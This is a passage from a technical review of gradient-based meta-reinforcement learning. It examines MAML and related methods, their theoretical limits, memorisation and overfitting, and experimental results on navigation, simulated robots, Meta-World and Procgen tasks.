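The smaller step works for the steep task but slows adaptation on all the others. In a large network, the loss has different curvature in different directions, and the steepest direction limits the step size for all of them. If a new task has a curvature of 9 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a step of 0.2 is safe, but it takes 114 steps to remove 99% of the loss in the flat direction. At 20 episodes per step, as in Finn and colleagues' cheetah experiment, that would be 2,280 episodes. The new task's curvature is also unknown, so finding a safe step size takes trial and error, and in reinforcement learning each trial needs new episodes.

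### Policies that start out confident and wrong

A policy can learn very slowly even when every step improves it. Suppose an agent chooses between two levers and the left one gave the reward in every training task, so its initial policy pulls the right one once in 1,000 episodes. In the new task, only the right lever gives a reward, which is 100. With exact gradients and a step size of α = 0.1, the policy needs about 100 steps before it pulls the right lever regularly. A policy that initially pulls the right lever 50% of the time pulls it 92% of the time after one step.

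Estimating the gradient from sampled episodes makes this worse, because in 98% of batches of 20 episodes the pre-trained agent never pulls the right lever, so it gets no reward and its gradient estimate is zero. On average, it would need about 50 batches, or 1,000 episodes, to get its first reward. The agent meets the definition of consistency because it will eventually learn the task, but it would have done far better with no pre-training.

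Exact gradients and good exploration do not remove the problem. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, studied policies with a separate weight for every state and action, a setting in which other researchers had proved that policy gradients find a near-optimal policy. They showed that the number of steps can be as large as

(1/η) · |S|^(2^(Ω(1/(1 − γ))))

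where η is the step size, |S| is the number of states and Ω hides a constant factor. If that constant were only 0.05, then with γ = 0.99 and 100 states the exponent would be 2⁵ = 32, and the learner would need on the order of 10⁶⁴ steps. This holds even with a favourable starting policy and starting states that make exploration easy.

Li and colleagues constructed environments to be this hard, so the result does not predict how long a robot will take to learn. But it means that a guarantee of eventual success gives little assurance of success within a fixed number of episodes. Li and colleagues suggest adjusting the update rule or adding regularisation to speed up learning, whereas MAML's inner loop uses the plain update.

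In the extreme case, the policy never collects a useful reward, as in the earlier example of an agent that searches four corners when the reward lies elsewhere. Xiong and colleagues observed this failure in a navigation task with sparse rewards, where the MAML-trained agent explored only in the directions it had trained on.

### Can one step represent any learning rule?

A separate theoretical result often appears alongside the consistency argument. Finn and Levine (2017) proved in *Meta-Learning and Universality* that MAML, which learns only an initialisation, can be as expressive as a recurrent network that learns an arbitrary update rule. After one gradient step, a sufficiently deep ReLU network can approximate any function of the adaptation data and the test input, provided the function does not depend on the order of the adaptation examples.

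Depth matters because a gradient step on one example can change a single weight matrix only by a matrix of rank one, which carries little information. The combined change to a product of N matrices can have rank N. Finn and Levine choose the weights so that information about the example's input and label flows through separate parts of the network, which lets the step store both. The construction works for squared error and the usual classification loss, but not for every loss function.

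This theorem concerns which initialisations exist, and it weakens the consistency argument for short inner loops. If one gradient step from suitable weights can reproduce any learning rule, it can also reproduce a bad one, such as a rule that switches between two memorised gaits whatever the target speed. An inner gradient step therefore does not guarantee a sensible result on a new task. Any advantage of gradient descent on unfamiliar tasks has to come from something else, such as many further steps or a tendency of the outer loop to find initialisations that extrapolate well. Finn and Levine found wider extrapolation than with recurrent learners, though only in supervised experiments.

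### Value functions need a different argument

The argument that small enough steps always help fails for temporal-difference learning. Suppose a network has one weight w and estimates the value of a first state as w and of a second state as 2w. Every reward is zero, so both true values are zero. If the recorded data contain only moves from the first state to the second, an update with γ = 0.99 changes w to

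w + α(0.99 · 2w − w) = (1 + 0.98α)w

The estimate moves away from zero for any positive step size α. Lowering α only slows the divergence, whereas it solved the problem in the quadratic tasks. The update is not gradient descent on any fixed loss, because the target 0.99 · 2w changes with the estimate.

Mendonca and colleagues give this mismatch as the main reason MAML is hard to combine with value-based learning. Slow bootstrapping, described earlier, adds to the problem. They implemented the combination but never got it to work, even in the easiest environment.

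MIER (model identification and experience relabelling) applies gradient-based adaptation to a model of the environment instead of the policy. It trains a network to predict the next state and the reward. This is regression, so the supervised form of MAML applies. The inner loop changes only a short vector of numbers that the model takes as an input. The policy also receives the adapted vector, which identifies the task.

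On an out-of-distribution task that vector may be unlike any that the policy trained with, so this first stage is not consistent. MIER then continues in three steps:

1. More gradient steps improve the model on data from the new task.
2. The model replaces the rewards and next states in stored experience from the training tasks with its predictions for the new task.
3. The policy and value function continue ordinary training on this rewritten experience.

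The second step assumes that all tasks share the same states and actions. Mendonca and colleagues also hold back 20% of the adaptation data and use the model only if it predicts that part well enough.

MIER restores the guarantee only for the model, which should reach a local optimum of its prediction error on the new task's data. The stored experience may include states that the agent has not visited in the new task, and in those states the policy learns from the model's extrapolations. For example, if the cheetah has never run faster than 2, the data contain little direct information about the rewards at a speed of 3. Exploration also limits this approach, although the agent can practise on many more states than it visited during adaptation.

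Consistency is also not a reason to prefer MAML over other ways of preparing a network. Xiong and colleagues point out that a context-based method becomes consistent in the same sense if its weights keep training on the new task, and they recommend this as a baseline for any study of out-of-distribution adaptation. Multi-task pretraining with fine-tuning is also consistent, and so is training from random weights. A learned initialisation can only change how long adaptation takes, and it can make adaptation slower, as the lever example shows.

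## Experiments on variations of one task

Theory does not determine how much data a learned initialisation saves, so this has to be measured in experiments. In the earliest experiments, Finn and colleagues (2017) varied a goal position, a target speed or a direction of travel and kept the agent's body and the physics the same.

### Navigation and running in 2017

In the 2D navigation task, the agent is a point that must move to a goal on a plane. The policy receives the point's current position, but not the goal's, and chooses a velocity of at most 0.1 per step along each axis. The reward at each step is minus the squared distance to the goal. An episode ends after 100 steps, or as soon as the point comes within 0.01 of the goal. Finn and colleagues picked a random goal in a unit square for each task. They trained with one inner gradient step on 20 episodes, then tested on new goals with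 up to four gradient steps on 40 episodes each.

The running tasks use the cheetah and the *ant*, a simulated four-legged robot that moves in three dimensions. In one set, the target speed varies, up to 2 for the cheetah and up to 3 for the ant. In the other, the robot must run forward or backward, and the reward is its speed in the required direction. Each gradient step uses 20 episodes, or 40 when the ant has to learn a direction. In the target-speed tasks, the ant earns a bonus for every step, because it could otherwise reduce its total penalty by ending the episode early.

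Finn and colleagues compared MAML with three baselines: multi-task pretraining followed by fine-tuning, fine-tuning from random weights, and an oracle that is told the task and serves as an upper bound. They tuned the step sizes of the two fine-tuning baselines by hand. For two of the tasks they also tabulated results for a *context vector* method, in which the policy has a few extra inputs and the gradient steps change only those inputs.

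| Average return | Before adaptation | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D navigation, MAML | −40.4 | −11.7 | −3.3 | −3.2 |
| 2D navigation, context vector | −42.4 | −13.9 | −5.2 | −3.2 |
| Cheetah direction, MAML | −50.7 | 293.2 | 313.5 | 315.7 |
| Cheetah direction, context vector | −40.5 | −44.1 | −38.3 | −42.5 |

After one gradient step, a cheetah that had made no useful progress ran in the right direction at an average speed of about 1.5. Two more steps added little. In navigation, the second step helped a good deal, although training had optimised only for performance after the first. On the running tasks, MAML also adapted much faster than pretraining or random weights, and pretraining sometimes did worse than random weights.

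As in curve fitting, however, the pretraining baseline is at a disadvantage. If running the wrong way earns a negative reward, any single policy's returns on the forward and backward tasks cancel out, so the policy learns nothing from joint training, except perhaps to save effort. With target speeds between 0 and 2, the best single policy without adaptation runs at about 1.0 every time. MAML's lead over pretraining therefore shows mainly that the method can handle conflicting tasks.

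### How new are the test tasks?

The direction experiment has only two tasks, and the agent trains on both, so the experiment measures how quickly the agent recognises which of the two it is facing. It cannot detect learner overfitting, because a policy that has memorised two gaits and uses the rewards to pick one of them would be a perfect solution.

Goals and target speeds vary continuously, so a test goal is almost certainly one the agent has never trained on, but it will be very close to one that it has. Training ran for up to 500 rounds of 20 navigation tasks, or up to 10,000 goals in the unit square. With 10,000 training goals, a random new goal lies on average about 0.005 from the nearest one, and the episode ends once the agent is within 0.01 of its goal. The cheetah's 20,000 training speeds are even closer together.

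These are legitimate tests of adaptation, because the agent has to infer the goal or speed from its rewards. But it only has to infer two coordinates for navigation, one number for speed, and a yes-or-no answer for direction. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* notes that acting well in any member of such a parametric family takes almost the same high-level skills. *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark* (2025) similarly criticizes the early benchmarks for mostly changing dynamics or goals within similar families. The 2017 results show fast adaptation within a narrow family that the training tasks cover densely, but they don't show what happens with few training tasks, targets outside the training range, or a different kind of task.

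### Which layers adapt?

Finn and colleagues measured returns, so their experiments don't show what the gradient steps change inside the network. Raghu and colleagues studied this in image classifiers, separating the *head* (the last layer) from the *body* (all earlier layers). The head has to adapt in these tasks, because an output unit that stands for "dog" in one task may stand for "airplane" in the next. The two explanations of what MAML learns, rapid learning and feature reuse, differ on how much the body changes during adaptation.

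One study trained networks with ordinary MAML on MiniImageNet and then blocked the inner loop from updating some layers at test time. With one labelled example per class, accuracy was 46.9% when every layer adapted and 46.3% when only the head did. With five examples, the drop was slightly larger, from 63.1% to 61.0%.

They also compared each layer's activations before and after adaptation using *canonical correlation analysis* (CCA). CCA finds the weighted combinations of units in each version of the layer that correlate most strongly, and gives a score between 0 (unrelated) and 1 (identical). The body layers scored above 0.9 and the head below 0.5. The same pattern appeared after 10,000 of the 30,000 training rounds.

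If the body hardly changes, the inner loop may not need to update it. Raghu and colleagues tested this with ANIL ("almost no inner loop"), in which the inner loop updates only the head, in training as well as at test time, while the outer loop still trains all the layers. On MiniImageNet, ANIL scored 46.7% with one example per class and 61.5% with five, close to MAML's 46.9% and 63.1%. On Omniglot tasks with twenty characters and one example of each, it scored 96.2% against MAML's 93.7%. Raghu and colleagues also removed the trained head at test time and classified each image by how similar its features were to those of the labelled examples. This scored 48.0% and 62.2% on MiniImageNet, so nearly all of the performance on these tasks comes from the features.

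The same test can evaluate features from other kinds of training. With one example per class, MAML's features gave 48.4% accuracy, compared with 39.7% for an ordinary classifier trained on all the training classes, 32.9% for an untrained network with random weights, and 26.5% for joint training on the few-shot tasks. Joint training did worse than no training because the tasks attach contradictory labels to the same images, much as the forward and backward tasks require contradictory actions. The ordinary classifier, which has consistent labels, closes about 60% of the gap between joint training and MAML. The size of MAML's apparent advantage therefore depends heavily on the pretraining baseline.

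### Policies that adapt only their last layer

Raghu and colleagues also ran ANIL on three of the 2017 reinforcement learning problems, with the same network and the same single inner step on 20 episodes. The cheetah has six driven joints, so the policy's output layer, or head, contains only about 600 of its more than 10,000 weights. They reported averages and standard deviations over three random initialisations.

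| Problem | MAML | ANIL |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, direction | 170.4 ± 21.0 | 363.2 ± 14.8 |
| Cheetah, target speed | −139.0 ± 18.9 | −120.9 ± 6.3 |
| 2D navigation | −20.3 ± 3.2 | −20.1 ± 2.3 |

Raghu and colleagues conclude that ANIL matches MAML, but on the direction task ANIL's return was more than twice MAML's. This is weak evidence that adapting the body does harm, because their MAML scored well below the 293 that Finn and colleagues had reported after one step. They had trouble running the original code and used another implementation, and they suggest that large variation between random initialisations may explain the mismatch. The result supports the claim that adapting the body is unnecessary for these tasks. It does not show that a policy trained with full MAML leaves its body unchanged when it adapts, since the similarity measurements were on images.

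Adapting the output layer was enough to change the cheetah's direction, but adapting the context vector in the 2017 table did not help. The context vector adds inputs that stay constant during an episode, so it can only shift the thresholds of the first hidden layer. Where a small set of adaptable weights sits in the network can therefore determine whether it works on a task, although Finn and colleagues attributed the context vector's failure to a less flexible outer loop.

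The target-speed scores are not good evidence that the policies adapted to their targets at all. A cheetah that stands still misses a random target between 0 and 2 by 1.0 on average, so it scores about −200 over 200 steps. This fits Finn and colleagues' remark that random weights scored below −200. A cheetah that always runs at 1.0 misses by 0.5 on average and scores about −100, which is better than both MAML at −139 and ANIL at −121. A real fixed-speed policy would score somewhat worse than −100, because the cheetah has to accelerate from rest and may lose a little reward for effort. Scores before adaptation and a fixed-speed baseline would help to settle whether the policies adapted.

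MAML's objective allows this outcome. Deleu and Bengio (2018) point out in *The effects of negative adaptation in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* that the case for meta-learning assumes adaptation improves performance on the task at hand, but that the usual training enforces this only mildly, if at all. The outer loop rewards a high return after the inner step, regardless of the return before it, so a good policy that ignores the data can score as well as one that uses them.

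### One job in Meta-World

ML1, the easiest test in Meta-World, uses the same kind of variation with a simulated robot arm. The arm learns one task, such as pushing a puck to a goal, from 50 combinations of object and goal positions, and is tested on held-out combinations. The policy does not observe the goal position, so it has to find the goal by trial and error.

Yu and colleagues' paper gives 50 held-out positions, whereas Farama's *Benchmark Descriptions*, the current documentation, gives 10. The difference matters when a policy gets a perfect score. If it succeeds at 10 of 10 random positions, one can be 99% confident only that it would succeed at 63% or more of all positions. With 50 of 50, that lower bound is 91%.

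ML1 is a stricter test of generalisation than the 2017 tasks, because 50 positions cover the table much more thinly than 10,000 goals cover the unit square. It also allows memorisation overfitting. Each training task pairs an object position that the policy observes with a goal position that is hidden from it. A large enough network could memorise the 50 pairs and infer the goal from the puck's starting position, just as it could infer the cheetah's target speed from a coloured light.

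MAML and ANIL do not seem to have overfitted to the training positions in *Insights into Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Saitas-Zarkias, 2021), a thesis at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology. After 3,000 training rounds on the pushing task, both succeeded at all 10 held-out positions. Meta-World counts an attempt as a success if the object ends up within a small distance of its goal. This measure is easier to interpret than return because reward scales vary between tasks.

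Saitas-Zarkias tried both methods with two policy optimisers, TRPO and PPO, and the TRPO versions learned more reliably. They also beat the MAML results that Yu and colleagues had published for the same task. A weak ML1 score for MAML may therefore be due as much to implementation and tuning as to the idea of learning an initialisation.

ANIL's success at pushing shows that the image result also holds for a robot arm, but ANIL did not save computing time there. On MiniImageNet with one example per class, ANIL trained in 55 minutes and MAML in 1 hour 50 minutes. On the larger version of Meta-World with ten training jobs, a round took about 390 seconds with either method, and each full run took about 13 days. Simulating the arm probably takes most of that time, and updating fewer layers does not reduce the number of episodes to simulate.

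### When a task needs a new feature

When only the head adapts, the policy's average action is a weighted sum of the features that the body computes. Adaptation can change the weights but cannot add new features. This may be enough for pushing, since every goal requires the same information about the puck and the gripper. Opening a drawer might depend on a feature that the body never learned to compute.

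In a minimal example, the state has two independent parts, x₁ and x₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The network outputs w(u₁x₁ + u₂x₂), where u₁ and u₂ are the body and w is the head. Suppose the correct output in every training task was some multiple of x₁, so that the initialisation is u₁ = 1, u₂ = 0 and w = 1. In a new task, the correct output is x₂. The loss, half the mean squared error, starts at 1, and the step size is 0.1.

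| Gradient steps | Loss, head only | Loss, all weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.22 |

When only the head adapts, it can only learn to ignore x₁, so the loss never falls below 0.5 however much data it gets. Adapting all the weights can reduce the loss to zero, but slowly. After one step, the network has only 9% of the response to x₂ that it needs. The initialisation doesn't speed up learning of the missing feature, so the rest of the adaptation is ordinary gradient descent. These steps use exact gradients, and adaptation would be slower with policy gradients, which are estimated from samples.

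Real networks are less limited than this, because a hidden layer of 100 units usually contains some features that happen to be useful. The untrained network in Raghu and colleagues' comparison reached 32.9% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. Whether the available features are good enough depends on how much the new task shares with the old ones, and a researcher can't tell this from the score on a narrow family of tasks.

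The example also shows a limit of similarity scores. After one step with all weights adapting, the body computes 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂, which has a correlation of 0.99 with the original feature x₁. CCA would therefore show almost no change in the body, although the task needs a completely different feature. A high score suggests that the old features were suitable if performance is also good, as on MiniImageNet. If performance is poor, a single step may just have been too short to build new features.

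This affects how to read the other half of Saitas-Zarkias's thesis, which covers training on ten kinds of Meta-World job and testing on five others. CCA showed minimal changes in the MAML policy's layers when it adapted to the new jobs, which the thesis presents as evidence for feature reuse. But MAML showed signs of outperforming the other methods on only two of the five new jobs, compared with nine of the ten training jobs, so the minimal changes are at least as consistent with a failure to learn the new jobs.

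ANIL also fell behind MAML on this larger set, whereas the two had tied on pushing. Saitas-Zarkias infers that complex tasks need more than an update to the head. Alternatively, adapting the whole network during training may lead the outer loop to better features, even if those features barely change at test time. Freezing the body of a MAML-trained policy only at test time, as Raghu and colleagues did with images, would separate the two explanations. The difference may also be noise. Saitas-Zarkias warns that there were too few runs for firm statistical conclusions, even though the project used more than 11,000 hours of training.

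Results in image classification also suggest that reusing features can hurt performance on unfamiliar data. *Meta-ticket* (2022), a paper about few-shot learning, discusses BOIL, which reverses ANIL by adapting the body in the inner loop and keeping the head fixed. BOIL outperformed both MAML and ANIL when the test images came from a different data set than the training images. Training a learner to change its features may therefore prepare it better for tasks that need new ones, at least in supervised learning, where the learner does not have to find its own data.

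## Experiments that vary the number and spread of training tasks

The 2017 policies trained on thousands of goals or speeds from a small range, so a new target was never far from an old one. Other researchers have since used fewer training tasks, a wider or narrower range of tasks, or inputs that identify the task. The experiments that are easiest to interpret are in supervised learning, where poor exploration and noisy policy gradients cannot affect the results.

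### Inputs that identify the task

Yin and colleagues altered the sine-wave problem so that a network could skip adaptation. Each training curve had one of 20 amplitudes, and the network received a code for the amplitude along with its usual input. MAML solved the problem easily without the code, but when given the code it learned what each one stood for and ignored the adaptation points. At test time the amplitude could take any value in the range and the code was random, so the memorised codes were useless.

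Their remedy, *meta-regularisation*, makes it expensive to store answers in the weights. Each weight that the inner loop leaves alone becomes a random number with a learned mean μ and standard deviation σ. Training adds a penalty for every such weight, equal to a constant β times

(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) / 2

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a standard normal distribution. A weight that is pure noise (μ = 0, σ = 1) adds nothing to the penalty, and one held precisely near 1 (μ = 1, σ = 0.1) adds 2.3 nats. Memorising a table of amplitudes requires many precise weights, whereas the network can get the same information from the adaptation data without a penalty. In the two settings that Yin and colleagues tabulate, the penalty reduced MAML's error from 0.46 to 0.16 and from 0.13 to 0.06.

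The penalty also lowers an upper bound on the error on new tasks. The bound shrinks as the number of training tasks grows, so with more tasks the weights can hold more information without raising it. However, the bound is far too loose to determine how many tasks are enough. With 50 tasks, ten evaluation examples each and 100 nats in the weights, it adds about 3.5 to an error that lies between 0 and 1.

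A more realistic test used images of objects on a table. The network had to predict how far an object had turned from a reference orientation, which was different for every object. A network can memorise the references of the 50 training objects, but it can find a new object's reference only from the adaptation data. On 15 new objects, MAML had a mean squared error of 5.39, which meta-regularisation reduced to 2.26. Multi-task pretraining with fine-tuning had an error of 7.33. The models that memorised had a lower training error than the ones that adapted, so choosing models by training error would have favoured memorisation.

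### How severe is memorisation?

The size of these effects depends heavily on the implementation. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Generalization in Meta-learning via Task Augmentation*, reran the comparison on the same kinds of problem. In the image tests, every class kept the same label in all the training tasks, so a network could memorise the labels.

| Test | MAML, Yin | With meta-regularisation, Yin | MAML, Yao | With meta-regularisation, Yao |
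|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, 20 classes, 1 example | 7.8% | 83.3% | 87.4% | 89.3% |
| MiniImageNet, 5 classes, 1 example | 26.3% | 43.6% | 32.9% | 35.0% |
| MiniImageNet, 5 classes, 5 examples | 41.6% | 53.8% | 52.0% | 54.4% |
| Object orientation (error, lower is better) | 5.39 | 2.26 | 3.10 | 2.91 |

MAML fails almost completely on Omniglot in one set of runs and does well in the other. On object orientation, Yao and colleagues gave the network ten adaptation examples, and their two results are within each other's margin of error. Rajendran and colleagues found that this is partly because the original orientation baseline used weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, which made it underfit. Removing the penalty lowered MAML's error from 5.39 to 3.74.

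I would not conclude from this that memorisation is an artefact.

 

In Rajendran and colleagues' MiniImageNet runs, the random seed alone determined which kind of overfitting appeared. With one seed, accuracy on the training tasks was high before any adaptation, which indicates memorisation overfitting. With another, adaptation raised accuracy on the training tasks but the model still did poorly on new tasks, which is learner overfitting.

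### Shuffled labels and other augmentation

Rajendran and colleagues also separated the effect of conflicting labels from that of variety. They trained MAML on MiniImageNet in three ways, always with five classes per task and one example per class. The task counts below follow from the data set's 64 training classes.

| Training scheme | Possible training tasks | Accuracy on new classes |
|---|---|---|
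| Fixed groups of five classes, fixed labels | 12 | 30.2% |
| The same groups, labels shuffled | 1,440 | 42.7% |
| Any five classes, labels shuffled | 915 million | 46.0% |

Shuffling the labels within a group makes the tasks contradict each other, so the network has to use the labels in the adaptation data. This brought most of the improvement, although it added no images or new combinations of classes. Choosing classes freely multiplied the number of tasks by more than 600,000 and added 3.3 points. Prototypical networks, which classify an image by its distance to the examples, showed the effect of variety alone because label order doesn't affect them. They scored 32.5% under both fixed-group schemes and 37.2% with free choice.

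On Omniglot, which has 1,623 characters, MAML reached 98% accuracy on five-character tasks even with fixed groups and labels, if training stopped early. A few hundred fixed tasks were apparently enough there, although Omniglot is also an easier data set.

Regression tasks have no class labels to shuffle, so Rajendran and colleagues added the same random number to every target in a task. If the number is one of four equally likely values, identifying it takes two bits, which the network can get only from the adaptation data. Adding the number lowered the error in predicting object orientation from 3.74 to 2.34 for MAML without weight decay.

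Yao and colleagues argue that a constant shift adds little knowledge because the network can learn it by adjusting only a bias. Their method, MetaMix, blends each evaluation example with an adaptation example, mixing the targets in the same proportion as the inputs or hidden activations. On their orientation test, MetaMix reduced MAML's error from 3.10 to 2.44. The random shift reduced it to 2.55, and the difference between the two methods was within the margin of error. MetaMix also helped on a drug-activity problem with about 4,100 training tasks, so augmentation can still help when there are many tasks.

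### When a policy can memorise

In reinforcement learning, a policy can memorise its training tasks only if its observations reveal which task it is in. For example, a robot arm that receives the goal position as an input can learn a separate behaviour for every training goal. Yin and colleagues identify such goal-conditioned manipulation as a setting where memorisation is likely.

Hiding the goal prevents the policy from solving every training task without adapting, but the benefit of adapting still depends on how widely the tasks vary. When target speeds range from 0 to 2, a cheetah that always runs at 1.0 loses about 100 points an episode. When they range from 0.9 to 1.1, the same policy loses only 10 points, so training the policy to use its data in the outer loop improves the return very little.

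Offline training can make the shortcut possible again. In recordings of a good policy with a target speed of 1.5, the cheetah is already running at about 1.5 in most states. A network trained to imitate such recordings could learn to keep the cheetah at its current speed, which fits every training task without adaptation but helps little when the cheetah starts from rest.

The supervised remedies could be adapted to reinforcement learning when observations identify the task. In the earlier example, where coloured lights stand for target speeds, randomly reassigning the colours in every round would be equivalent to label shuffling. Yin, Rajendran, Yao and their colleagues tested their remedies only on supervised problems, so it is unclear how well these would work with noisy policy gradients.

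### Too narrow and too wide

Mehta, Deleu and colleagues (2020), in *Curriculum in Gradient-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, varied only the range of tasks used to train MAML. They report that too wide a range makes the agent underfit, even with extra gradient steps, while too narrow a range makes it adapt poorly to tasks just outside that range.

The main evidence comes from 2D navigation, where the standard experiment draws each goal coordinate between −0.5 and 0.5. Mehta and colleagues also trained with limits of ±0.3, ±1 and ±2, and tested the final policy, after one gradient step, on a grid of goals up to ±2.

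| Range of training goals | Seeds that converged, out of five |
|---|---|
| ±0.3 | 3 |
| ±0.5 (standard) | 5 |
| ±1 | 2 |
| ±2 | 1 |

The agent that trained on the whole test range failed to generalise to it, and a shortage of tasks does not explain this. With 20 goals per round, as in the original experiment, a random goal in the largest square would be only about 0.03 from the nearest training goal after 200 rounds. All the runs used the original step sizes and other settings, which suited goals within 0.5, so tuning may account for some of the failure.

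The evidence against the narrow range is weaker. If the range made no difference, a split at least as uneven as five against three would occur about 22% of the time, compared with 2% for five against one. Also, two seeds never learned to navigate, which is an optimisation failure rather than a case of learning the training tasks and then failing on new ones.

Mehta and colleagues propose a remedy, *Meta-ADR*, which learns a curriculum of training tasks. A second network is trained to distinguish episodes collected before the gradient step from those collected after it. Tasks on which it succeeds appear more often in training, and a separate mechanism keeps the proposed tasks varied. In 2D navigation, the curriculum made training more stable and improved adaptation, most clearly inside the training range. It made almost no difference when a simulated ant had to reach a goal or run at a target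 speed between 0 and 3.

On a simulated humanoid that had to run in a given direction, the curriculum generally made results steadier, but results without it were erratic. With ordinary random sampling, a humanoid trained on headings from 0° to 180° scored 221 ± 92 at 30°, while one trained on 180° to 360° scored 81 ± 22 at 330°. These scores should be about the same, because the two tests are mirror images. Training on the full circle gave 65 at 30° and 81 at 330°, so the narrower range more than tripled the return at the first heading but made no difference at the second.

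Widely spread tasks may not share a good starting point. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* notes that a network of limited size can serve only a limited number of different tasks. Zhang (2020), in *Characterizing Policy Divergence for Personalized Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, tried keeping several initialisations. The experiments used particles that had to reach a fixed goal but had different controls, so the command "right" might move one of them down. The method clusters the trained policies by behaviour, keeps one representative of each cluster, tries them in the new environment and adapts the best. It beat starting from random weights and pretraining in a different environment, and seemed to beat Reptile by varying amounts. Some pretrained policies began by moving in the wrong direction. Zhang calls the evidence preliminary, and the comparison did not include MAML.

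### How many tasks?

More training tasks do not always help. In *Information-theoretic Task Selection for Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Luna Gutierrez and Leonetti (2020) trained MAML on a fixed set of 40 target speeds for the cheetah and another 40 for the ant, instead of drawing new speeds in every round. They then trained on only a selected subset of these tasks. A task entered the subset if its optimal policy differed enough from those of the tasks already chosen, and if further learning on at least one of five validation tasks made that policy's actions less random. Training on the selected subset gave better returns on new speeds than training on all 40 tasks or on random subsets.

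The selection has an advantage over the baseline because it uses five extra tasks from the test distribution and a fully trained policy for every candidate task. Those policies must be trained before meta-learning begins, so the selection does not save data overall. Luna Gutierrez and Leonetti also trained on the five validation tasks alone, and the full training set was not always significantly better across their six domains. When tasks differ in only one number, five examples may cover much of what there is to learn.

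The number of tasks affects other learners differently. Mitchell and colleagues removed a growing share of the cheetah's target speeds from offline training. MACAW, their gradient-based method, did reasonably well at every density, while multi-task pretraining with fine-tuning got steadily worse as tasks were removed. PEARL learned fairly well with 5 to 20 tasks but failed with fewer or many more. Its task inference and value networks often became unstable in their experiments with many offline tasks, so its failure there looks like a training problem rather than overfitting.

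The clearest curve of performance against the number of tasks comes from *A Brief Look at Generalization in Visual Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2020), which used Procgen, a collection of video games that generates each level from a random seed. In the paper's version of Coinrun, the coin lies at the far left or far right of the level, and in Heist the agent collects keys to reach a gem. The agent sees only its immediate surroundings and plays each level twice, so it can explore in the first episode and go straight to the target in the second.

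The agents trained on between 10 and 100,000 levels and were tested on new ones. At the training-set sizes that Procgen's designers recommend, 200 levels in easy mode and 500 in regular mode, the generalisation gap was large. Closing it took about 10,000 levels, as many as ordinary reinforcement learning needs. The gap was smaller in Heist, but only because the training score was also low.

Training only on hard levels could also prevent the agent from learning at all. Easy levels alone were enough to prepare it for levels of mixed difficulty in Heist but not in Coinrun, where careless exploration can kill the agent before it learns anything useful.

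Alver and Precup report results only for RL², because they could not train the other methods they tried. They left out MAML because earlier work had found that it needed too much computation on high-dimensional problems, so 10,000 levels is not an estimate for MAML. A policy trained with a gradient-based learner could also memorise where the coin is in each training level, though, because each level has a recognisable layout. The published scores come from the second episode, so they do not separate memorisation from learner overfitting. High first-episode scores on the training levels but not on unseen levels would point to memorisation.

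Recent work on gradient-based learners has focused on choosing tasks. *Coreset-Based Task Selection for Sample-Efficient Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains MAML on a weighted subset of tasks whose gradients differ from one another. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Objective and Meta Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Estimation*, divide the tasks into groups that train well together. They first train one policy on all the tasks, then use stored gradients to estimate how well it would perform after fine-tuning on various subsets. The groups improved results by 13% in their meta-learning experiments. The estimate is accurate to within about 2% while the weights stay within 1% of their starting values, but the error can reach 10% when they move by 5%.

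### When adaptation makes things worse

A gradient step that raises the average return can still lower it on some tasks, which Deleu and Bengio call *negative adaptation*. They repeated the 2017 target-speed experiments and plotted the return before and after one gradient step for each speed. The step helped at most speeds, but it clearly lowered the return for cheetah targets between 0.6 and 1.1 and ant targets between 0.6 and 1.6. Those ranges contain a quarter of the cheetah's training tasks and a third of the ant's.

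The affected speeds are those at which the initial policy already did best, and Deleu and Bengio suggest that the policy had specialised in them. Sampling noise may also contribute. Even at an optimal policy, where an exact gradient would be zero and leave the policy unchanged, a gradient estimated from 20 episodes is rarely zero. MAML has also trained the weights so that small steps change the behaviour a great deal.

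MAML's objective ignores the return before adaptation, so the adaptation step can lower the return on some tasks. Deleu and Bengio proposed a constraint that the step must, with high probability, not lower the return on most tasks. In early experiments, the constraint did not significantly reduce the problem.

Mehta and colleagues looked for the same effect in the humanoid. Policies that did well after adaptation had usually improved, while poor ones stagnated or got worse, and the learned curriculum did not help. Random variation alone would produce part of this pattern. Improvement is the return after adaptation minus the return before it, so a final return that is high by chance also makes the improvement look larger.

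The ant's learning curves differed by target speed. Performance improved steadily throughout training only for targets close to zero, where the ant can nearly stand still. At higher speeds it levelled off or declined, which an average over all targets can conceal.

A gap between training and test success can also appear when the tasks are more varied. *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark* trained MAML on ten kinds of robot-arm task. Early in training, MAML did better on the test tasks than on the training tasks. Success on the training tasks then kept rising, to 21.0%, while success on the test tasks levelled off and slipped to 13.2%. Underfitting is the larger problem here because the training score is so low. On the test tasks, extra gradient steps kept improving the policy for closing a door. For opening a drawer and placing an object on a shelf, most of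 the gain came from the first step, and later steps added little or lowered the return.

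## Experiments on tasks outside the training range

Researchers can train an agent on a fixed range of tasks, such as running at target speeds from 0 to 3, and then test it outside that range, for example at 3.5. The results depend heavily on how much data the agent gets on the new task, which ranges from one episode to tens of thousands in the studies below.

### A few episodes: the −500 and the −100

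*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, a survey that traces the field up to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, reports that MAML scores about −500 on out-of-distribution cheetah speeds, while memory-based methods score about −100. Other passages of the survey give different figures, with MAML "not better than −400", RL² at about −150, and VariBAD, which feeds the policy a running estimate of the hidden task, varying between −100 and −300.

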